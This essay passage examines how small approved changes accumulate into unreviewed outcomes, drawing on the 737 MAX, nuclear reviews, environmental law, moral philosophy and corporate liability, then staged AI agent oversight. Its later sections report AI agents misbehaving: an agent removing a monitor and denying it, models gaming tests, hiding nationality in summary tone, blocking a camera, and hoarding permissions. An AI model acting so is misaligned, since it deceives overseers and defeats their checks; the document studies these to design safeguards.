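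The outdated analysis also underestimated how far the stabilizer could move. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Boeing had considered an MCAS failure lasting three seconds, which would move the stabilizer 0.81 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. The crew of the Indonesian flight, and the crew who had flown the same aircraft the day before, took about eight seconds to respond. In eight seconds the stabilizer could move about 2.2 degrees, close to the new limit, whereas the old limit would have stopped it after 2.2 seconds.

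Perfect records would not have revealed the danger from the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing kept these sensors from the previous model, and the review of changes did not cover them because MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that reviewers also examine the areas "affecting a change".

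Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already had a version. The tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and shut off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. The MAX resembled its predecessor in one respect and the tanker in another, but the combination was new. Medical devices with several predicates carry the same risk.

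The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents that went to separate groups. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's airliner programs, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the agency's behalf.

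Unplanned drift explains only part of this case. In 2013, Boeing employees recorded a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the company never submitted documents detailing the 2016 redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing says it told regulators about MCAS's expanded range many times, but even if it did, nobody at the FAA put the information together.

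### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

Most countries with nuclear power require a periodic safety review, a fresh assessment of the whole plant, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-25, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), uses the same interval. The European Union requires a review at least every ten years.

SSG-25 divides the work into 14 safety factors, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, aging, the analysis of possible accidents, outside hazards such as floods, staffing, procedures and emergency plans. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built. They combine their findings in a global assessment, which considers how problems under different factors might interact. For example, a worn pump and an outdated procedure could each be tolerable alone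 but dangerous together if the procedure depends on the pump.

The reviewers also have to deal with accumulated modifications. *PSR Safety Factors*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), says the accident analysis must reflect every equipment modification since the last review or the last update of the safety report. Reviewers check whether the safety margins still exist. They would need to do this at a plant that had used many of the "minimal" increases that the American rule allows for single changes. A 2025 draft revision of the IAEA's guide also gives the cumulative effects of aging and modifications as a reason for the reviews. These effects matter more as the world's reactors get older. By August 2024, about 68 percent of them had operated for more than 30 years (IAEA 2024).

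The United States does not require such reviews. The NRC relies on resident inspectors, performance data, reports of events at other plants, and a review of aging equipment when an operator applies to extend its license. It argues that continuous oversight deals with problems as they appear, whereas a ten-year schedule might encourage people to save them for the next review. The reviews also take up many engineers' time and could become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod safety case did.

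Supporters of periodic reviews reply that continuous oversight mostly examines one event or change at a time. They also point out that a plant can satisfy every condition of its license while falling far behind what regulators would demand of a new plant. American rules make that gap harder to close, because before requiring an upgrade the NRC generally has to show that it would bring a substantial safety benefit worth its cost. In a scheduled review, the operator has to explain the gap even if no incident has drawn attention to it.

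The two approaches are compatible. The IAEA calls routine and special reviews the "primary means of ensuring safety" and treats the ten-year review as an addition to them. The American system may well catch urgent faults as quickly. Its weakness is that no one has a regular duty to examine all the modifications together, but the NRC could add that duty while keeping its inspections.

### Laws against splitting projects

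Reviews of the whole system are of little use if people can avoid them by splitting a project into smaller ones. Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades, because many countries require an assessment only when a project is large enough or likely to do significant harm.

Ireland, for example, required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if it covered at least 50 hectares, so four neighboring sites of 45 hectares each could together destroy 180 hectares of bog without one. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in September 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland's thresholds for peat extraction and some other land uses. Ireland had considered only a project's size, ignoring its nature and location, and had not ensured that small projects would be assessed if they were likely to do significant harm together. The court held that splitting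 a project must not defeat the purpose of the law. Its ruling also covered the combined effect of separate projects, so it did not depend on developers' intent. This makes it easier to enforce than a ban on deliberate splitting, and it could also cover unplanned losses like those of the New England marshes.

American law once had similar language. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider an action together with past, present and reasonably foreseeable future ones, whoever carried them out. They also barred agencies from treating a significant effect as insignificant by breaking an action into small parts. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects, and in 2022 the Biden administration restored it.

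In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that had issued the regulations, moved to repeal all of them. The repeal took effect in April 2025, and the council made it final in January 2026. The council also noted that the relevant section of the act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies now follow their own procedures, which can differ.

The Supreme Court narrowed the required studies further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It ruled that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies about how far a study should extend. Supporters argue that open-ended studies delayed useful projects for years and gave opponents endless grounds to sue.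 Those are serious problems, but narrowing the studies makes it easier for each agency to assess only its own project while no agency assesses the combined effects.

The act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of their own actions. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider pending proposals together if they will have a combined effect on a region. Both American and European law make officials consider cumulative effects, but neither requires them to reject a project because the assessment is unfavorable.

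### What should trigger a review

A rule for whole-system reviews has to specify when they happen. The common triggers have different blind spots.

| Trigger | Works well for | Can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Aging, slow change and new knowledge | A burst of changes between reviews | Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants |
| Number or extent of changes | Rapid or repeated redesign | One modest change with large effects | The proposed test for new aircraft certificates |
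| Budget spent | Harm or cost that people can measure as it builds up | Anything the budget does not count | Cost limits for US weapons programs |

A ten-year review schedule would have been useless for MCAS, which went from redesign to certification in less than a year. Triggering a review after a set number of changes would have been faster, but people then have to decide what to count.

An FAA advisory committee tried to solve this problem for aircraft. At present, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the aircraft requires a "substantially complete" investigation. FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) proposes an objective test. For large airplanes, a new certificate would be necessary if a change, or an accumulation of changes, affected at least three of these five characteristics:

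- the main physical layout or overall construction
- the airframe, for instance if the fuselage is more than 40 percent longer or the exposed wing area more than 30 percent larger
- several critical systems, if the changes extensively affect the aircraft's architecture or the way the crew interacts with it
- the principle of propulsion
- thrust or maximum takeoff weight, if it changes by more than 45 percent

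The committee preferred this combination to a single limit because a number alone can be a poor guide. One Cessna business jet, for example, had increased in weight or thrust by as much as 87 percent without needing a substantially complete investigation.

International regulators want to measure these changes from a "reference type design" instead of the latest version, so that manufacturers can't stay below the limits by comparing each model with its predecessor. The committee, which consisted largely of industry representatives, generally opposed a separate reference. If one is required, the committee wants manufacturers to be able to add a newer reference after a full demonstration of compliance, with some exceptions from the latest standards. Moving the baseline after a full review is reasonable, but each exception would make that review less complete.

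The test would not have caught MCAS on its own, because a software change would affect at most one of the five characteristics. The committee therefore also recommended a better method for finding which parts of an aircraft a change affects. It most recently recommended, in FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), that reviewers account for all previous relevant design changes when they judge whether a new one is significant. The FAA has not yet turned these proposals into rules.

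Given these blind spots, it makes sense to set several triggers and hold a review when the first is reached. A serious surprise should also count as a trigger. The ruptured duct on XV227 was a reason to reconsider the whole hot-air system immediately, whatever the date or the number of modifications.

### Whether whole-system reviews find more

The evidence that these reviews find what single reviews miss is mostly indirect. The 737 MAX allows a rough comparison, because two teams examined MCAS after the first crash. The FAA's draft review, from February 2019, found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". Eight months later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review identified the outdated safety analysis, the overlooked sensors and the fragmented descriptions. It had a broader assignment, which supports the case for reviewing the whole system, but its members also had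 a second crash to learn from and knew to study MCAS. Their view that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design is informed but can't be tested.

Periodic reviews of nuclear plants regularly lead to improvements, but a list of improvements does not show which ones routine inspectors would have found anyway. The value of the reviews also depends on what they are required to cover. Japan had periodic reviews before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, when a tsunami flooded the plant. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident listed periodic safety reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards among the areas where Japan's rules had not fully matched international practice.

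Researchers could directly test whether reviewing the whole system catches faults that reviewing each change separately misses. They could take a retired design with a long series of modifications and add several faults that arise only from combinations of changes. One group of engineers would review the changes one at a time, and another would spend the same number of hours reviewing the finished system with the full list of changes. Both groups would also need to review some designs without added faults, because a group that flagged everything would find every fault but be of no practical use.

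## Who is responsible when no single approval authorized the outcome

A review can show that a system has changed too much without settling who is responsible. In the data migration, the company lost its only copy of the original records, but all three managers argue that nobody did wrong, because each authorized only small changes and none of those changes was wrong to approve.

Each part of this argument from innocent steps can fail. Request 38, to delete records the agent had already copied, looked like a small change. It would have mattered little with a working backup, but the backup was off, so approving it made thousands of uncertain merges permanent. What a manager authorizes depends on the state of the system when she signs as well as on the wording of the request, so a request that would have been harmless in the first week can be wrong to approve in the third.

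Even if every approval was reasonable, someone may still have done wrong outside the approvals themselves. Someone at the company chose to let three managers answer requests without seeing one another's decisions, and nobody asked for a list of everything the agent could now do.

The defense sometimes succeeds. If a manager had checked the system's status page before approving request 38, and the page had wrongly shown the backup running, she would have a good excuse. A bad cumulative outcome is a reason to look for fault, but it doesn't prove there was any.

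### The harmless torturers

In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference any one notch makes, but a thousand notches leave him in agony. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong, even if it harms no one by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer could say that his notch made no difference, so it isn't one of the acts that together caused the harm.

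The migration log shows who approved what, but Nefsky also asks why belonging to a group should make an act wrong, and we can't learn that from the log. A manager who had approved only a clearer format for the agent's progress reports would also be in the log, but it would be odd to blame her for the lost records.

Parfit later withdrew his suggestion. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain what is wrong, as long as people count tiny effects on many victims. He imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and gets a chance to press the button. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says lightning did it. Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether lightning or other torturers had primed them, because pressing the button would have the same effect on the victims.

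Like the nephew, a later approver can find out what has already happened. Even if the manager who receives request 38 didn't turn off the backup, that doesn't excuse her for approving the deletion, whether a colleague or a power failure turned it off. Parfit tied blame to what people have reason to believe when they act, and didn't accept unreasonable beliefs as an excuse. So if she could have opened the log in a minute, she can't excuse herself by saying she assumed there was a backup.

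### Kagan's butcher and Nefsky's two drivers

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) also defends judging single acts, using probability. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer. A customer who can't tell which purchase will trigger the order should expect to make one more chicken suffer, on average.

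Kagan then imagines a light on the counter that turns from green to yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. An approver with a running total is like a customer who can see this light. A purchase made on green can still do harm, because if exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any of them, including the first, could have prevented the order by not buying. An early purchase is safe only if later customers will stop at yellow, so a manager who grants request 5 should care whether anyone will still be keeping the total at request 38.

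The expected effects of a request also give approvers a reason to ask for the total. Suppose each of forty requests saves two hours, but one of them will cause a loss of 400 hours, and the approver doesn't know which. Approving a request blindly saves two hours but causes an average loss of ten. If reading the log for ten minutes would identify the dangerous request, doing so is better than approving blindly or refusing everything.

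This reasoning needs at least one step that makes a difference. Kagan argues that even the torture machine must have one, because the victim's description of his pain has to change at some point. Arntzenius and McCarthy gave much the same reason about the self-torturer. Two neighboring settings might feel identical until he compares each with an earlier one, which is also a reason for approvers to compare each change with the original baseline.

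Nefsky replied that a small change in the cause of a harm, such as the current, need not change the harm itself. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not refute its conclusion, and that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold anyway.

Nefsky's later objection, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, is more troubling for approvers. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one trip by each produces the same emissions and the same benefit, the two trips have the same expected effect. Judged by expected effects, either both trips are wrong or neither is, although only Lavish seems to be doing wrong. Similarly, one manager might approve thirty requests without reading the log, and another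 might approve a single request of the same kind. Judged one at a time, the approvals could look equally bad, but the first manager has more to answer for, and her habit of approving without checking should be judged too.

Approvers may also say that a colleague would have signed if they had refused. Nefsky describes a similar argument by Mark Budolfson about climate change, that if one car trip pushes emissions past a threshold, another would have done so an instant later. The excuse is weaker for three managers than for billions of drivers, because a manager can log a refusal, and the next manager would then have to overrule it knowingly.

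### Many hands and group agents

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them. He wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole.

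Parfit argued that blame is not a fixed amount that people can divide, since two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve half the blame of a lone murderer. Adding a fourth signature to a form therefore doesn't reduce the other three signers' responsibility, though it may make them feel safer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA's flight readiness reviews on similar grounds, saying that requiring every responsible party to sign "in effect renders no one accountable."

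Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that some organizations are agents in their own right and can bear responsibility themselves. A group's procedures can lead to a judgment that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee will allow the deletion only if the copies are complete and the backup works:

| | Are the copies complete? | Does the backup work? | Is deletion safe? |
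|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each of the two conditions separately and bases its decision on the results, it approves a deletion that two of its three members think is unsafe. On List and Pettit's view, the committee itself may be responsible for the decision. Parfit disagreed, holding that only individuals can deserve blame.

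The migration managers signed separately, so they never formed a joint judgment about the total, even a mistaken one. Using the same log did not make them a group agent. But their company could have required someone to judge the total, and that is a better reason to hold it responsible than the fact that its employees signed.

### Two prosecutions

Courts have had to decide whether they can convict a company by combining what different employees knew or did. A leading American case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank didn't report these withdrawals, although banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The court held that the reporting duty depended on the total cash McDonough received,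 however many checks he used.

The trial judge had told the jury that if several employees each knew part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't escape responsibility by doing so. The bank's conviction stood, although McDonough and the two head tellers tried with it were not convicted.

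On the same reasoning, if one migration manager knew that the backup was off, another knew about the merging and a third knew about the deletion, the company knew that it could not undo the merging. But the bank case is a weaker precedent than it looks for cases where every employee acted innocently. The jury also had to find that an employee had willfully broken the law or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". The prosecution also had evidence of individual guilt, so it didn't have to build its whole case from innocent acts. A former teller testified that a head teller had deliberately skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer."

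Later courts have limited the idea of "collective knowledge." In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government use it to prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims.

English law made it hard to convict a large company of manslaughter. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain had no indicator light to show whether they were shut, although captains had asked the company for one. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the operator, P&O European Ferries, of manslaughter. Prosecutors had to show that someone senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty, and could not combine several people's failings.

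Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, but prosecutors no longer need to prove that an individual director was guilty. This makes the act better suited to accumulated failings than the old rule was, though it covers only deaths caused by gross breaches.

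### Whether explaining an organization excuses its members

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions." It rejected the conclusion that it is unfair to blame people for decisions shaped by years of precedent and schedule pressure, which organizational explanations like Vaughan's can seem to support. The Board also told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for their part in the accident. But it warned that replacing people would not fix NASA and could give the false impression that the problems had been fixed.

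The board mostly asserted this, but there is a good argument for it. An explanation of why most people in a job would act a certain way doesn't show that they had no choice. The managers who canceled the request for pictures of Columbia apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used "proper channels." NASA's culture helps explain that reaction, but the managers could still have asked why the engineers wanted the pictures. An explanation can also shift blame, since an engineer who lacked data has a better excuse than the officials who decided what data to collect.

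### Agents and the people who click

AI agents add two opposite worries about responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because the people who build and operate them can't fully predict or control what they will do, so they can't fairly be blamed. Madeleine Elish warned that the wrong person may be blamed. In her "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

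Asking a person to approve every step seems to close Matthias's responsibility gap, but it may do so by making that person a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for someone who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The company can show who approved each action, even if the approval prompts gave that person little chance of seeing where the work was going.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that calling an agent "autonomous" hides human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. They don't think current AI systems can bear moral responsibility. Their point still applies when a user has approved every action, because someone else chose the agent's possible actions and what its approval prompts would show. They also blame the speed of agents, which can act before people intervene. An agent that waits for approval gives its user time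 to intervene, but most of Anthropic's testers still approved the dangerous command.

A user who approves two hundred separate requests has consented to their combined effect only if the user could see that effect. Suppose ten neighbors each phone a house to ask if they can park on the lawn, and whoever answers says yes. Nobody in the family has agreed to ten cars. If the neighbors had come to the door instead, whoever agreed to the tenth car would have seen the other nine. An agent's user is like the person at the door only if the earlier approvals are in plain view, and a log that takes an hour to read hardly counts.

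Contract law can be stricter. The contractor that refitted the consulate in Wuhan lost its claim for the combined changes because it had settled them one at a time. That seems fair to a business that could have reserved its claim in writing, but less fair to someone whose only options were "allow" and "deny". Consent also can't settle what the company owes outsiders, such as the customers whose records it lost, because they never approved anything.

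### An owner, a duty to ask, or strict liability

The simplest remedy is to make one person responsible for the combined result of all the approvals and give her the power to stop the work. She then can't say that she approved only a small part. The arrangement fails if she lacks the time or authority to refuse, because she will be blamed for an outcome she couldn't prevent. Her responsibility must also be properly handed over when she leaves. The FBI's Trilogy project changed managers so often that naming one person would not have been enough.

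Every approver has a duty to ask for the running total. This duty removes the excuse of ignorance and usually takes little effort to meet. The First Circuit gave some legal support for such a duty when it said that the bank employees' failure to inquire, given what they suspected, could count as flagrant indifference. The duty is useless if nobody keeps the total, or if approvers ask for it and don't read it. The company or the agent's supplier should therefore have a duty to put a short, accurate total beside each request.

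Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its agent causes to others, even if nobody was careless. Injured customers would not have to identify which approval was at fault, and the company would have a financial reason to monitor the combined effect of its approvals. An example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, which Nefsky discusses, helps explain why this can be fair. Two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost. Likewise, a company can owe compensation for a project it chose to run, even if it does not deserve blame for every step.

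Strict liability has drawbacks too. It does nothing about losses that fall only on the company, and it may discourage useful work. If only the user's company pays, the supplier has less reason to improve its prompts. A rich company may also treat payments as an ordinary expense. Congress intended the bank reporting law to prevent this, saying companies should not shrug off serious violations as "a mere cost of doing business."

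Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Companies can adopt the other two remedies, a named owner and a visible total, without waiting for a new law. Together, these would have made the migration's drift harder to miss and fault easier to assign, while strict liability would mainly have helped the customers afterward.

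## Guarding a staged AI execution regime against cumulative drift

Even if one manager had owned the whole migration, she could have judged only what she could see of it, and a staged execution regime can let her see more. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* keeps planning, evaluation and execution apart. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, with limits on time and money. An approval then covers one bounded stage, such as copying the customers' names and addresses by Thursday.

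Drexler expects small tasks with deadlines to make AI systems easier to correct, since an agent given one has little reason to resist a new plan or gather power. That is a good safeguard against an agent with large ambitions of its own, but drift can accumulate without such an agent. A commenter on the post raised the related worry that a system of mostly well-behaved parts could still be under pressure as a whole, for instance to win itself a larger budget.

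### Where drift enters

Drift can enter most obviously through amendments. Monitoring is supposed to lead to better plans, and each revision usually starts from the latest version. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that correcting AI is not a problem "when plans include plans for revising plans." Such plans make it easier to change course, but they don't limit how far a long series of revisions can move from the original plan.

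The goal's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. A planner can come to read "move the customer records" as "give the company a clean customer database", which would justify merging any records that look like duplicates. This is more likely when the planner for each stage works from the previous stage's notes instead of the original request.

Permissions tend to outlast their purpose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured unneeded permissions in 12 short simulated workflows, counting one unit for each step a permission remained available after the agent last needed it. Agents that received permissions as needed and kept them accumulated an average of 13 units per workflow. When each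 permission expired at the end of its step, the count was zero, and the agents could still do all the required work. The zero was guaranteed because the researchers had told the system exactly what each step needed. A real company would sometimes misjudge those needs and block useful work.

An old approval can also pass to a different agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that someone may replace the model, its memory or its helpers during a task, and asks whether the earlier authorization should still count. The trading experiments give a reason to check this, because newer models that took over a drifted portfolio often failed to correct it.

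Finally, the agent that did the work often writes the summary of it. An approver who reads only that summary can't discover what the agent overlooked or misdescribed. For example, one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor and then denied removing it.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure puts together safeguards that engineers, regulators and statisticians have used separately:

1. Before work starts, freeze the approved plan. Store the goal, the permissions, the limits on total change and a copy of the starting data where the agent can't edit them.
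2. Log every departure from the plan, including those that someone approved. Have something other than the executing agent measure it.
3. With each request, show the approver the single change and the total since the start.
4. Halt the work when any limit is spent.
5. Let only a full review set a new baseline, and give that review to someone who did not approve the earlier steps.
6. Carry the old departures into the new baseline, so that the next reviewer sees them too.

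Software can enforce much of this. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that formally checks a plan, then blocks any action the plan does not allow at its current point. In one example, a model handling a cancellation tried to skip a required check. The system blocked it and listed the available actions, and the model then did the check. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes a fixed outer limit on what the agent may do. Within that limit, the agent can be given more or less freedom as evidence comes in, but nothing it does during the task can move the limit itself. A person therefore does not have to approve every action, and the agent's access stays restricted for the whole session.

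Permissions should end with the stage that needed them, and a helper agent should never have more permissions than the agent that created it. *L3M* (2026) enforces the second rule for authority and budget as work passes down a tree of agents. In the original migration, the agent that could renew its own login and issue new ones would have broken both rules.

The full review is the only step that needs a lot of human time. The reviewer compares the frozen plan with the current system, considers what people have learned since the plan was frozen, and decides whether to undo some of the work, stop, or approve a new plan. Research is mixed on whether a new reviewer is less inclined to continue a failing project, but one who approved none of the earlier steps has no past decisions to defend.

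### A 40-step migration

Suppose the equipment company next moves 100,000 spare-parts records to a new database in 40 steps. The plan lets the agent alter up to 2,000 of them (2 percent) to fix errors it finds. Each step alters 200 records (0.2 percent) that no earlier step has altered.

| After step | Share of records altered | If reviewers check each step against 2% | If software checks the running total against 2% |
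|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Passes | Continues |
| 10 | 2% | Passes | Halts |
| 20 | 4% | Passes | Never reached without a review |
| 40 | 8% | Passes | Never reached without a review |

A check on single steps passes all 40, although the agent ends up altering four times as many records as the plan allowed. A stricter limit on each step would not be a good substitute. To keep the total within 2 percent over 40 steps, the limit would have to be 0.05 percent, or 50 records, per step. That would block the first step, as well as a single useful correction of 500 records in a migration that needed no others.

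At the halt, the reviewer compares some of the altered records with the frozen copy. She might find that the agent has been removing a stray letter from the end of part numbers, and that on some pumps the letter marks the 230-volt version. In that case, restoring 2,000 records is a small job. But the halt doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. She might instead find that the old database did contain more errors than anyone expected, and approve a plan that allows 8 percent.

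Suppose instead that reviewers keep allowing another 2 percent. Three extensions, after steps 10, 20 and 30, allow a total of 8 percent. If the counter resets each time, each reviewer sees that the project has altered 2 percent of its records, but if earlier departures carry over, the second reviewer sees 4 percent and the third sees 6. The same applies when an agent finishes one run and starts another. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that safeguards that reset with each run can miss harm that builds up across runs, whereas a count that never resets can limit the total.

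The arithmetic also depends on the agent reporting every alteration. If it reports only half, the total appears to be 2 percent after step 20, when it is really 4 percent. Comparing the new database with the frozen copy avoids this problem and takes little effort for records. Comparison is harder for work such as rewriting a report, where someone has to judge how much has changed.

### Auditing against the original goal

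*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest tested design for most of this. A manager model reads the original task and a record of verified progress, then defines one subtask with criteria for success. It can't use the computer directly. An executor does the subtask without seeing the full history of earlier rounds. An auditor, which can view files and screens but not change them, then checks what happened. The executor's claims count as progress only after the auditor confirms them, and the manager rereads the original task before choosing the next subtask.

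Ma and colleagues tested the system with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus on three sets of long computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without the system | With it | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (mixed desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many, counting output only |

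Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost. The first two comparisons are more convincing because the model used the same underlying software with and without the extra roles. On OSWorld, the baseline came from published results in which the model took one screen action at a time, while the new system could also use the command line, so some of that gain may have come from better tools.

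One case shows why a separate auditor helps. The task was to apply heading styles to a document through the word processor's menus. Working alone, the model edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the full system, the executor used the menus, the auditor checked all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89 out of 1.

These results measure task completion. The manager doesn't keep a running total of approved departures, and the benchmarks don't include people granting one small extension after another. The auditor would also accept a drifted subtask if the manager had written the drift into its criteria. In most of the tests, the same model filled all three roles, so the auditor may have shared the executor's blind spots. Drexler proposes using diverse evaluators partly for this reason.

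In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version. Their automated manager splits a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's transcript and files, and either marks the task solved or sends the agent back with comments. Small models had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient chart of 98 files. A single audit by a larger model raised average completion from 10 to 26 percent for the smallest model, from 54 to 70 and from 44 to 78 percent for the two middle ones, and from 92 to 98 percent for the largest of the four. Each figure comes from 50 runs, and the audits used at most 1 percent of the tokens.

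That is a large benefit for very little overhead, but it is weak evidence about drift. The scoring program checked whether the files existed, which is little evidence that their contents were right. The model that improved most had often been trying to save files where it had no write permission, and the audit reported this to it. Zhao and colleagues describe no comparison group of agents that were simply told to try again, so a plain reminder might have produced part of the gain.

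### What MONA removes and what it leaves

Audits look for drift after an agent has acted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to change what the agent learns to want in the first place. They work with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Ordinarily, training favors the action at step *t* that leads to the largest total:

reward at *t* + all expected later rewards

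An agent trained this way can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if no person would have understood the plan. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a person's or another model's judgment:

reward at *t* + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

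Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In the second, a model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on it. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary by describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants, but it did not learn this with MONA. In the third, a simple simulated agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

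In a staged regime, MONA would remove a training incentive for salami-slicing. An agent that requested exact-match merging would get no training reward for making near-match merging easier to request later. This is valuable because it doesn't require the overseer to detect the scheme.

But the migration involved no scheme. Each request looked useful, and an overseer scoring the requests one at a time would probably have rewarded them all. MONA doesn't address this kind of drift, which nobody steers. If the overseer's standard loosened over time, training would reinforce whatever they had come to accept. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step, or remove the incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. They advise making steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

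Another MONA result affects how a company should use its audits. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of the loan decision, which a fixed copy of the model made, the hidden nationality came back. A company can safely use audit results to decide whether a project should continue, but also using them to reward the earlier steps could restore the incentive that MONA removes.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because MONA can prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand, and because the risks were still limited. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 make the second reason less persuasive.

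### Cost and rigidity

All this checking costs money. A commenter on Drexler's post guessed that running many models against one another would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Measured overhead is lower but varies a lot. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the auditor used between 19 and 38 percent of the system's tokens and the manager between 2 and 8 percent. On a set of 17 game tasks, the system tripled the token use of Qwen 3.7-Plus but cut that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 by a third, apparently because the better model needed fewer repeated attempts. *L3M* reports using many more tokens than Claude Code for a similar number of model calls per solved task.

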